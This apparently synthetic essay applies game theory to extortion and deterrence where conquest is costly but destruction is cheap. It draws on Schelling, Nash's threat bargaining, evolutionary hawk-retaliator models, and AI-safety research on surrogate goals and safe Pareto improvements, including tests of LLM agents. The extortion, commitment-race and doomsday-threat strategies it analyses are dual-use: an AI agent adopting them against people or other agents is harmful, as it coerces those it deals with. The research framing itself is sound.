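# Cheap Defense Against Conquest, Cheap Destruction, and Whether Threats Still Pay

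## Defense against conquest and defense against destruction

The people of a walled town may be safe from every army in their region and still lose their harvest to anyone with a torch, because the walls enclose the houses and the fields lie outside. They have strong defense against conquest, which is the ability to stop another agent from seizing and using what one holds. They have almost no defense against destruction, which is the ability to stop another agent from ruining what one holds, whether or not that agent gains by it. ("Agent" covers anything that acts on a disposition: a person, a state, an animal, a computer program.)

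Raiders who cannot storm a town can still demand a fifth of its grain in return for leaving its fields alone. If the townspeople agree, the raiders live off aggression without breaching the walls. Many writers on war, and some on the far future, expect aggression to fade wherever defense takes few resources, because nobody gets rich by attacking walls that hold, but this reasoning covers only seizure. Bargaining theory, biology, the history of states and gangs, and even cosmology have some bearing on whether agents that live by threats can earn enough to persist over many generations or many rounds of copying.

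### Taking and being given

The distinction between storming the town and sending the messenger comes from "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force means taking or keeping something by being stronger than whoever stands in the way. Coercion means getting the other side to hand it over, or to stay away, for fear of harm. Schelling remarked that brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, since it needs no decision from the other side. Coercion needs a victim who has something to lose, understands what the coercer wants, and believes that complying will end the danger. Townspeople who expect the raiders to burn the fields anyway have no reason to hand over any grain.

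A bargain must also be possible. The victims must lose less by paying than they would from the harm, and the coercer must want the payment more than it wants to hurt them. Raiders who simply hated the town would reject every offer and burn its fields.

Schelling argued that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but one side's pain does nothing to reduce the other's. Two neighbors cannot both overpower each other, but they can easily both hurt each other, and stronger defenses against conquest on either side do not change that. He also observed that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". Any gain comes from the threat, and it is largest when nobody has to carry the threat out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged by European standards, yet Schelling still attributed the Danes' submission to violence. A lack of damage is therefore poor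 evidence that nobody is being extorted.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack, first in a 1959 monograph and then in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial means making an attack likely to fail, which a writer in War on the Rocks describes as making the target "indigestible". Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards.

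Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares denial and punishment with the help of a formula from another political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to work when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C the cost to the attacker, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B the benefit of the attack. The formula is rough, since an attacker pays at least some of C whether or not anyone responds, but it brings out how much the probability matters. If the prize is worth 100, a response that is 90 percent certain deters as soon as C + R exceeds about 11. A response that is only 20 percent certain has to cost the attacker more than 400. Yamashita, following Snyder, rates denial as high in probability and low in damage, and punishment the other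 way round, because a defender may hesitate to carry out a terrible reprisal against an enemy who can answer in kind.

The town's walls and archers deter by denial, but they can't stop a man with a torch in a distant field. Unless the townspeople post guards over every acre, they must rely on punishment, by threatening to burn the wheat of anyone who burns theirs. Cheap destruction therefore pushes defenders toward the less certain kind of deterrence. It also gives peaceful people a reason to own the same torches as the raiders.

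### Why the two costs come apart

A conqueror has to reach the target, survive its defenders, keep control of it afterwards, and find it still worth having. If each of these four steps had an independent 60 percent chance of success, the conquest would succeed about 13 percent of the time. A conqueror must also limit the force used to avoid destroying what is being seized. Some of the quickest ways to take a granary, for example, ruin the grain.

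An attacker who only wants to destroy has to succeed once, and can flee or die afterwards without undoing the damage. Someone who makes twenty attempts at arson, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has a 64 percent chance of starting at least one fire. Writers on computer security call the corresponding problem in their field the defender's dilemma. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's...* pairs this dilemma with the IRA's statement to the British government after the 1984 Brighton bombing that the group had to be lucky only once.

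Analysts often express the difficulty of an attack as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. This ratio depends on the attacker's objective. In a hypothetical example from The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* (2026), a country would have to spend three times as much as its neighbor to seize half the neighbor's land (a ratio of 3:1), but only as much as the neighbor to seize all of it (1:1), because the defenders are too few to cover the whole territory. Destroying the land is a different objective with its own ratio, which need not rise or fall with the ratio for seizing it.

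The two kinds of defense can even move in opposite directions. Later in the same essay, the country walls off its borders, which cuts the cost of repelling an invasion from six times the invader's cost to the same amount. A third country has a stock of contagious pathogens but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls ease that fear, so they leave the country that built them more exposed to a biological attack even as they make it harder to invade.

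For much of history, though, the costs of the two kinds of defense were closer than the walled town suggests. An army that stands between the enemy and the homeland protects the fields as well as the capital, and Schelling called military victory the "price of admission" to hurting people. His example comes from Xenophon, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian commander. The commander first had to scatter the enemy's soldiers. He then burned villages and sent prisoners into the hills to tell the inhabitants that he would destroy their crops next unless they came down and submitted.

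The exceptions arise where defenders can neither move nor shield what they value, as with the Cheyenne winter camps that General Sheridan set out to attack in 1868. They also arise where attackers already live among their victims, as in the Algerian war, and where a weapon such as a nuclear missile flies over the defending army.

Combining the two costs gives four kinds of world. The examples come from Schelling, except the gold, which fills a cell he has no example for.

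| | Destruction is cheap | Destruction is dear |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest is cheap | Austria in 1938: too weak to resist Hitler, who could threaten it openly before a shot was fired | A store of gold with no guard: easy to carry off, hard to ruin |
| Conquest is dear | **The world in question.** Cyprus during the fighting between Greeks and Turks: each side could hurt the other indefinitely, and neither could quite take or hold what it wanted | Germany in 1914–18: the Allies could not hurt the Germans decisively until they had beaten the German army |

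The boundaries between the cells are blurry. The blockade of Germany hurt civilians, and Schelling counted those who died of influenza among its victims, but he judged blockade "not quite up to the job" of forcing a surrender by itself. The Cypriot cell differs from the others because an aggressor there has no better option than the threat. Hitler could invade Austria as well as threaten it. Where conquest is expensive and destruction is cheap, an aggressor can profit only by threatening destruction, so if threats aren't profitable, neither is aggression.

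### The claim that cheap defense ends aggression

The claim under test is that when resources are much easier to defend than to seize, an aggressor uses up more than it gains. Agents who attack would therefore grow poorer than agents who stay at home and build, and aggressive dispositions would become rarer over time without anyone policing them.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, formalizes the part about peace. In a model where states choose how heavily to arm, a shift from extreme defensive advantage to extreme offensive advantage changes the only equilibrium outcome from peace to war. Even while peace lasts, states become worse off as the balance moves toward offense, because they must put more resources into arms to deter each other. The hope that strong defense will bring peace also appears in speculation about much longer timescales. Wiblin,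 in *War in space*, draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to ask whether the universe ends up mostly peaceful or mostly violent.

Trager's result concerns whether states fight. By Schelling's reasoning, states may still often give in to threats in a world without fighting, because a threat that works makes fighting unnecessary. The claim under test also goes beyond the equilibrium among a given set of states, because it concerns which dispositions become more common.

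How much the claim covers depends on what counts as offense, which writers define differently. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose definition *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's...* repeats, held that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Burning fields does not count as offense under this definition. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* describes nuclear weapons as strongly "offense-dominant", which makes sense only if ruining a country is a form of offense. The same world can therefore be defense-dominant in Jervis's sense and offense-dominant in the wider sense. It is better to keep the narrower usage, in which a defense-dominant world is one where holding resources costs much less than taking them, whatever it costs to destroy them.

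This ambiguity was central to an online discussion in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had given a talk, "Can goodness compete?", on whether agents with good values would lose out in the very long run to agents better suited to competition. One of his examples was a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted that such agents would burn much of the galaxy's resources, because he thought war in space probably favors the defender.

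Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a patch of space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The commenter asked what definition of "defense dominant" leaves out "poisoning the wells". Greenblatt answered that he had meant, roughly, that whoever gets to resources first can defend them with little effort from others who want them. Vacuum decay seemed to him like a separate category because it "gets no one any resources".

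Greenblatt's definition is clear, and it makes sense to treat the two dangers separately. His reason for separating them is that destruction gains nothing. Schelling started from the same point but went on to argue that the power to destroy can gain a good deal. An agent that triggers vacuum decay gets no resources, but it might get plenty by offering not to trigger it. A participant in the discussion took this more obvious route to profit for granted and described another that worked "without extortion". An agent in a hurry could doom its own region to a short life, so that slower rivals would lose interest in fighting over it. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible in principle.

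Elsewhere Greenblatt raised the possibility that vacuum decay would let agents with very small holdings destroy everything, unless someone polices or prevents it everywhere. If that is right, an agent could have the power to make demands with little wealth.

### Retaliators and threateners

A retaliator is an agent that does harm only in response to an attack. A threatener is an agent disposed to demand payment under threat, and to carry out the threat if the target refuses. The two may own identical weapons but use them under different conditions. A retaliator says "if you burn my fields, I will burn yours", while a threatener says "unless you send me grain, I will burn your fields". Schelling gives the example of a motorist, who threatens the same collision whether he is trying to hog the road or to keep his rightful share of it.

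Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) defines the standard terms. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Deterrence threatens punishment if the adversary acts, whereas the punishment in compellence usually continues until the adversary complies.

Extortion is compellence in which the threatener demands a payment for not doing harm it would otherwise have no reason to do. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations against Egypt. This was compellence but not extortion, because he wanted them to stop an attack and asked for no payment.

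A retaliator among peaceful neighbors never has to burn anything. A threatener has to keep making demands to live by them, and any demand may meet a payer, who is disposed to give in, or a refuser, who is disposed never to give in. Faced with a refuser, the threatener must either make the effort to burn wheat it could never have eaten or back down in front of its other targets. It therefore has a commitment problem, because it must bind itself in advance to an act it might not want to perform when the time comes. Retaliators have the same problem, since revenge does not restore a lost harvest.

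Retaliation and extortion are harder to tell apart when the parties disagree about who owns what. Raiders who think the valley was originally theirs will call the grain they demand rent, and will call the townspeople's refusal to hand it over theft. Anyone classifying real conflicts this way has to decide first what counts as the starting point.

### What it takes for threat-making to last

Fitness here means how fast a disposition increases its share of a population, whether by reproduction, copying, imitation or growth of resources. Suppose raiders hold a tenth of a region's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. After about 114 years the raiders hold half. Whether their share grows depends only on how their growth rate compares with everyone else's. If extortion did so much damage that the raiders' wealth shrank by 1 percent a year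 and everyone else's by 3 percent, the raiders would reach half slightly sooner, in about 108 years, but the region would be far poorer.

A disposition is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Whether it can spread while rare is a separate question. Threats might gain a lot for a few raiders among many people who give in, but little for a crowd of raiders targeting the same farms. In that case, threat-making would spread only up to a point.

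The case that threats still pay in a defense-dominant world therefore has three links:

1. Destruction is cheap, even though conquest is dear.
2. Threats of destruction are effective: enough targets pay, instead of refusing or hitting back.
3. Payment makes the disposition spread, after threateners have met the cost of making threats and of carrying some of them out.

Evidence for one link may not support the others. A weapon that could cheaply ruin a city may not frighten anyone into paying, and a gang that collects protection money every week may spend all of it fighting off other gangs.

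## Bargaining theory: when a threat to destroy earns a concession

Bargaining theory assumes that the raiders can burn the town, and is used to work out when the townspeople will pay and how much. It therefore bears mainly on the second link of the argument, that threats of destruction are effective. It bears on the third only by helping to determine the size of the payment.

### What the target weighs

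The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, reduces coercion to a small game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Suppose the threatener demands a payment x and threatens damage d, and the victim puts the chance of punishment after a refusal at q. Resisting then costs qd on average and complying costs x, so a victim who wants to keep average losses down pays when

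q × d > x

If the raiders could burn 60 out of a harvest of 100 and they ask for 20, the townspeople should pay if they think the chance of a fire after a refusal is above one in three. If the raiders ask for 50, the townspeople should pay only if they think that chance is above five in six. Raiders whose threat is doubted can therefore still collect something by asking for less. The formula leaves out some things that matter to victims. A town that would starve after losing 60 might pay even when the chance of a fire is much lower, and a proud town might not pay at all.

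Because q is the victim's belief, raiders without torches can collect from a frightened town. Raiders who fully intend to burn the wheat may get nothing if the town thinks they are bluffing. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, outside the scope of logic.

### Why anyone would believe the threat

*Factors of extortion scenarios* divides a single encounter into three moves. The threatener chooses what to threaten, or makes no threat; the target gives in or refuses; and the threatener then follows through or doesn't. The commitment problem arises at the last move. The raiders lose some amount c, say 10, by burning the field, so raiders who care only about grain will go home instead. The townspeople can foresee this and refuse, so raiders who expect a refusal can stay away.

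Making destruction easier does not solve this problem. A purely self-interested raider who loses even 1 unit of payoff by burning property would rather not burn it after a refusal. If farsighted agents met only once and could not commit to carrying out their threats, there would be no extortion, however easy their property was to destroy.

Ellsberg lists four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler appeared irrational because he was. A forfeit is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. If the raiders leave 15 with a third party, to be lost if they let a refusal go unpunished, they would rather burn the field and lose 10 than leave it alone and lose 15.

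Reputation can have a similar effect without a third party. Raiders who demand 20 from each of ten more towns could collect 200. Burning one field is worthwhile for them if it raises the share of those towns that pay by more than 5 percentage points. But a town that expects more raiders can make the same calculation. Refusing and losing 60 leaves it 40 worse off than paying 20, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than two later demands of 20. Reputation therefore favors whichever side expects more of these encounters, which is usually a roving band rather than a town it visits once.

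Schelling had another answer, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Without promising to burn anything, the raiders can camp beside the ripe wheat and light cooking fires, with perhaps a 5 percent chance each night that a spark sets the field alight. The town loses 3 a night on average, and after ten nights without a settlement the chance that the field has burned is about 40 percent. The raiders never have to choose a pointless act of destruction, because they only need to tolerate a small risk for longer than the townspeople can. The drawback is that some fields burn even though both sides would have preferred to settle.

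### Whether payment buys safety

Schelling's point that payment must end the danger changes the calculation. If r is the chance that the threatener does the damage anyway after taking the money, paying saves the victim only (q − r)d, and the condition becomes

(q − r) × d > x

With q at 90 percent, the townspeople would pay up to 54 to raiders who always spare the fields once paid, but only up to 24 to raiders who take the money and burn half the fields anyway. The threatener therefore needs a reputation both for burning the fields of those who refuse and for sparing the fields of those who pay.

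As *credible commitments* points out, people lose something by carrying out a threat that failed or keeping a promise that worked. An extortionist threatens harm if the victim refuses to pay and promises to refrain if the victim pays. The extortionist has to keep that promise after receiving the payment, just when a second demand looks most attractive. A blackmailer with a letter that would do 60 worth of harm can ask for 20 again and again. After three payments, the victim has lost as much as the letter's release would have taken, and the blackmailer still has the letter.

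Harvests are different because they grow back. Raiders who expect 20 every autumn have a reason to keep the town solvent, and a town that refuses once still faces the threat the next year. Repeated extortion can therefore be more stable than a single large demand.

### How large the payment is

Ellsberg's condition says when a given demand succeeds. To find out what the threatener can get, one needs a theory of how two parties settle on a figure, which Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, supplied by extending his earlier account of bargaining to cases where threats play a part. Both sides begin by choosing what they will do if they fail to agree, and the model holds them to it. Their choices determine a fallback, meaning what each would have left after a breakdown. Then they bargain. When holdings can move freely between them and neither is the better bargainer, each gets its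 fallback plus half of whatever agreement saves. Agent A's final share is

(total holdings + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

A threat thus helps its maker whenever it would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the maker.

Let A and B hold 100 each, and suppose that only A can destroy 60 of B's holdings, losing 10 of its own in the process. If talks fail, A has 90 and B has 40. Agreement saves the 70 that would otherwise be lost, and each side gets half of it, so A ends with 125 and B with 75. B therefore concedes 25, which is (d − c)/2, where d is the 60 B would lose and c is the 10 A would lose. If B can do the same to A, each would have 30 if talks failed, and neither concedes anything. The last two rows below change the numbers further.

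| Who can destroy what | Fallbacks (A, B) | Outcome (A, B) | B pays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A: 60 of B's holdings, at a cost of 10 | 90, 40 | 125, 75 | 25 |
| Both: 60 of the other's holdings, at a cost of 10 | 30, 30 | 100, 100 | 0 |
| A as before; B can destroy only 30 of A's, at a cost of 10 | 60, 30 | 115, 85 | 15 |
| A starts with 10 and B with 190; A can destroy everything, its own holdings included | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 90 |

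The formula does not include the cost of conquest. That cost would matter only if conquest were a better threat than destruction, which in the first row means that A could seize 60 of B's holdings for less than 70. Making B's walls ten times stronger rules out that threat but leaves the payment at 25. So if Nash's assumptions hold, aggression can be profitable even when conquest is costly.

B can get from the first row to the second just by being a retaliator, without making demands of its own, because A's attack would then set off B's reply and leave both with 30. This protection depends on A having something to lose. A town facing raiders who live in tents and own no fields stays in the first row whatever it does.

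In the last row, A owns very little but can destroy everything, like the small holders in Greenblatt's remark about vacuum decay. It ends up with half of the total. Retaliation is useless to B because A's threat already includes A's own ruin. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone would hand over 90 on these terms. Nash's model assumes that A must carry out its threat if B refuses, which is doubtful. The model therefore gives the value of a credible threat but not a way to make one credible. It also has only two parties, and a second poor party with its own device would complicate any settlement.

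### Refusing on principle

B might do better by making it known in advance that it never concedes. A would then have no reason to make the threat, since A would lose 10 by carrying it out and B would still refuse. Governments that forbid ransom payments reason this way.

B needn't refuse every time. A threatener that always follows through gains x when the target pays and loses c when it doesn't, so threats lose money on average if the target pays with a probability below

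c / (x + c)

With a payment of 25 and a cost of 10, this is about 29 percent. Raiders who can't tell payers from refusers face the same calculation for a whole region. But payers then benefit from their neighbors' protection, so it is unclear whether refusers would spread.

The policy of refusing has a weakness similar to the threatener's. Once the raiders are standing in the wheat with lit torches and clearly intend to burn it, paying 25 is better than losing 60. A refuser must bind itself to an act it will regret, and others must know that it has done so, because raiders can't react to a vow they haven't heard about.

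### Races, stubborn threateners and disputed demands

If the raiders publicly swear to burn the fields of any town that refuses to pay, a town that has made no commitment of its own should pay. But if the raiders know that the town has already outlawed paying, they should not swear the oath. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and when they rush, they are more likely to both commit before either learns what the other has done.

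The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs dividing a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, and their claims would then add up to 120 percent. Each AI could add an escape clause that drops the demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment, but it may leave the clause out if it expects others to exploit it by making high demands.

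*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that agents who can read each other's decision procedures can verify commitments to cooperate, but that aggressive commitments may also become more credible and so more attractive. In the town's case, this transparency helps both the refuser and the threatener.

Some threateners may ignore what the target has decided. Suppose a share k of raiders will burn the field of any owner who refuses, whatever they have heard about the owner, while the rest leave known refusers alone. An owner who pays loses 25 to every band that comes, while a known refuser loses 60 to each stubborn band and nothing to the others. Refusing is better on average if 60k is less than 25, or k is below about 42 percent. The case for refusal therefore depends partly on what the threateners in the neighborhood are like. It is weakest where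 some process has already selected for threateners that never back down.

Threateners might also punish agents for adopting the policy itself. Tobias Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that any move that makes an agent a worse target gives threateners a reason to retaliate, to discourage others from making it. He does not consider this argument conclusive. An obvious reply is that the threatener must still accept the losses that come with punishing refusers, and a target can refuse to give in to that threat too, so the exchange has no natural stopping point.

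For targets who refuse to give in to threats, the hardest problem may be deciding which demands count as threats. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with the two sides haggling over what the target will give to avoid an outcome that is worse for both. Baumann likewise thinks it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade. For example, if a neighbor will share a new well only on a 60:40 split, that could be described as hard bargaining or as a threat to leave the water in the ground.

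Two sides that refuse all unfair demands can still fail to reach a deal, because they may disagree about what is fair. If they are dividing 100 and one side will accept nothing below 60 while the other will accept nothing below 50, the whole 100 is lost. The side that believes in an even split can reduce the expected loss by accepting the demand for 60 with a probability slightly below five in six. The other side then expects just under 50 from that demand, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half. The deal then fails about one time in six instead of every time.

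### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make carried-out threats harmless while leaving threats as profitable as before, whereas refusal is meant to make them unprofitable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year. Someone who expects threats adopts an extra goal they did not previously care about, or gives one to an agent acting for them, so that threateners will target it. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across.

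*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial example. Alice tells Bob to leave the local market, or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob instructs the AI agent that makes his decisions to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she loses nothing by switching because the agent gives in just as often as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

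Suppose, using the figures from Nash's example, that the target gives in to 70 percent of threats and concedes 25 each time. Carrying out a threat against the original goal does 60 in damage to the target and leaves the threatener 10 worse off. A surrogate goal reduces the target's average loss from 35.5 to 17.5, but the threatener gains 14.5 on average either way. Surrogate goals therefore protect the target without making threats less profitable. Baumann acknowledges that they don't stop an agent from losing resources to extortion, or a malicious agent from growing more powerful on the proceeds.

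The scheme makes several demands on the parties:

- The threatener must believe in the new goal. Baumann notes that an agent which has come to care about platinum spheres has every reason to keep quiet about them, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.
- The target must not grow braver because the stakes are fake. If it gives in less often to threats against the sphere, the threatener will go back to threatening what the target originally cared about.
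- The two threats must stay about equally attractive. If platinum becomes cheap, threats become more frequent, and if it becomes scarce, threateners return to the old target. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the parties usually lack perfect knowledge of how attractive each threat is.
- The new goal must not distort the agent's behavior when nobody is threatening it, for instance by sending it around the world in search of platinum spheres.

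If the target treated surrogate and ordinary threats exactly alike, the threatener would have no reason to prefer either, so the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a small inducement to choose the surrogate. For example, the target might concede to a surrogate threat that would cost 9 to carry out as readily as to an ordinary threat that would cost 10.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models from 2023 and 2024, as targets, could respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. Just explaining surrogate goals to a model worked poorly. Two other methods got models to treat the first two threats almost alike. One trained the model on suitable responses. The other used three separate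 queries to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and ask for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals. The three-query method also changed behavior least when money might burn but nobody was making a threat, by at most 1 to 5 percent depending on the model.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could run the test. The experiment also had no threatener, so it shows that a target can respond to two threats in the same way but not whether a real extortionist would agree to switch.

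### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and someone better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call it safe if it is certain to be an improvement however the parties would otherwise have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

In their example two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one makes a claim, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country could also leave its army at home, but an unarmed country that meets an armed one loses 5, so both will arm. The improvement then works as follows:

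1. Each country orders its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other country gives the same order.
2. Each also orders its representative to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were worth −3, although in reality it is worth 1 to each country.
3. The representatives now face the same numbers as before, so whoever would have claimed the desert with an army claims it without one.
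4. If both make a claim, the representatives count it as a disaster, but no war takes place and each country gets 1.

Under the new orders, every outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces, and war no longer occurs. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each side claims the desert with probability 1/4, which gives a war one time in sixteen and an average payoff of 0.75 for each country. The new orders raise that average to 1. The proof doesn't depend on these probabilities. It assumes only that the representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

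It also needs each country to see that the other's representative really has strange new values, which is hard if the representative is a human committee. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that outsiders can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have agreed beforehand on a lottery over real outcomes for each pair of papers, so that every original payoff v becomes an expected payoff of 0.6v + 2. The winner of a standoff still expects 5, while the loser expects 2 instead of 0. A mutual naval claim, originally worth −10 to each, should come to −4 by this rule. Some of the lotteries still include a war, which the countries must fight if it is drawn.

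Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the parties make side payments or sell a kind of bet to an outsider. In one game of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a head-on collision, and every other outcome gives the pair 6 in total. The players agree to play the game on paper and avoid the crash in reality. If the paper game ends in a collision, they pay the 24 they have saved to whoever bought the bet. A buyer who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 should pay 2/3 for it, which raises the players' average total from 5⅓ to the maximum of 6. The players still bear the loss from a collision, but the money goes to the buyer instead of being destroyed in a crash. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player, payments made paper games far more useful. They also tended to give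 the players more to disagree about, because there is usually more than one possible improvement and the players may prefer different ones.

This selection problem could revive the original dispute as a dispute over which improvement to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that are computer programs able to read each other's code. If two programs' default ways of playing would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs check whether both would accept the same improvement on it, and play their defaults if not. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, each party will want a program of this kind, and will accept improvements at least until it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. Each party then does at least as well as it would by conceding everything.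 Accepting these improvements is safe because the other side gains no more from them than it would by conceding everything, so it has no reason to bargain harder.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works through a case with more at stake. Agent A demands half the say over a successor's values, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If they can renegotiate, both keep their demands, but after talks break down they struggle for control without the device, which is better for both than annihilation.

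These results depend on strong assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the programs commit independently, can inspect one another exactly, and don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate. There is also a moral hazard, because an agent that expects a breakdown to do little harm may demand 60 percent instead of 50. Its counterpart will join only if it trusts that this hasn't happened, and the Center on Long-Term Risk considers the right way to formulate that condition an open question.

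The better versions are designed to preserve each side's bargaining power. A threatener who could extract 25 before the improvement can still extract 25 after it, and has less to lose if the target refuses. This is an excellent result if the aim is to stop cities from burning, but it may slightly improve extortionists' prospects.

### Which values leave an agent exposed

Nash's example with two equally armed agents gives some support to an optimistic idea about long-run competition. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers the possibility that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain influence. If they can, their values don't handicap them, and they should roughly keep the share of influence they start with. Extortion doesn't change this as long as both sides can do the same damage and would give up the same amount to do it,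 because the two threats cancel.

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith lists ways the assumption can fail, including unique vulnerabilities and moral constraints. Both have clear counterparts in the bargaining formula.

One side has a unique vulnerability when its d is large and the other side's is not. Suppose B cares about the suffering of any creature anywhere, and A is one of Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to grow. A would lose 10 by breeding miserable creatures inside its own borders, and B would give up 60 to prevent it. B's defenses don't help, since A never touches anything that B holds. B can't make the same threat, because A doesn't mind suffering. Unless B can reach A's resources, B concedes 25. Baumann raises a similar worry about AI systems that learn human preferences, since the most effective threat against such a system might be to kill people. He mentions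 Stuart Armstrong's proposal to limit how bad an agent can consider any outcome to be, which would cap d. That limit would be hard to accept for someone who thinks that twice as much suffering is always twice as bad.

Moral constraints affect the other half of the formula. If B refuses to burn A's granary because A's captives eat from it, B's power to retaliate has no effect, and the payment rises from zero to 25. A rule against making threats first weakens B much less. B gives up the chance to extort others, but its ability to retaliate protects it from A just as well as if it also made threats first. Some scruples, such as honesty, may even help. A party that everyone trusts when it says it will refuse to concede can deter threats that a known liar could not, provided it is prepared to accept the harm when deterrence fails.

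## Evolutionary models: when threat-making spreads and when it dies out

In an evolutionary model, each agent follows a fixed disposition instead of reasoning about the others before it acts, as agents do in bargaining theory. Dispositions that earn more become more common, because their holders reproduce faster or because others copy them. These models bear on the third link of the argument, that payment makes threat-making spread. They also bear on the second link, because the share of targets that pay results from selection instead of being assumed.

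### Hawks, mice, bullies and retaliators

Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether it could also benefit the individual. In their computer simulation, two animals compete for a prize worth 60 points. On each turn, an animal can fight conventionally, for example by wrestling, fight dangerously, or retreat and give up the prize. Each dangerous move has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then loses 100 points and has to retreat. Animals also lose a few points for scratches and gain a small bonus for the time saved by short contests.

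The simulation included five dispositions:

- A mouse fights conventionally and runs from any dangerous attack. Later versions of the model call it a dove.
- A hawk fights dangerously until it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- A bully attacks dangerously but backs off if its opponent hits back.
- A retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks dangerously, and then it hits back.
- A prober-retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent doesn't answer it.

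The table gives the average score of the animal on the left against the animal at the top, over 2,000 contests for each pairing.

| | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
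| Prober-retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

When nearly every animal has the same disposition, nearly every opponent does too, so only the scores in that disposition's column matter. In a population of hawks, a hawk averages −19.5 and a mouse 19.5, so hawks can't remain the only type. Mice can't either, because hawks and bullies score 80 against them. If hawks and mice are the only types, the population settles at about 57 percent hawks, where hawks meet each other so often that they do no better than mice. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976) that contests between equals usually lead to such a mixture.

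Retaliators change the result, because in a population of them a hawk averages −18.1 and a bully 11.9, while retaliators average 29 against one another. In a Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith credited Price with seeing that retaliation could make ritual fighting stable.

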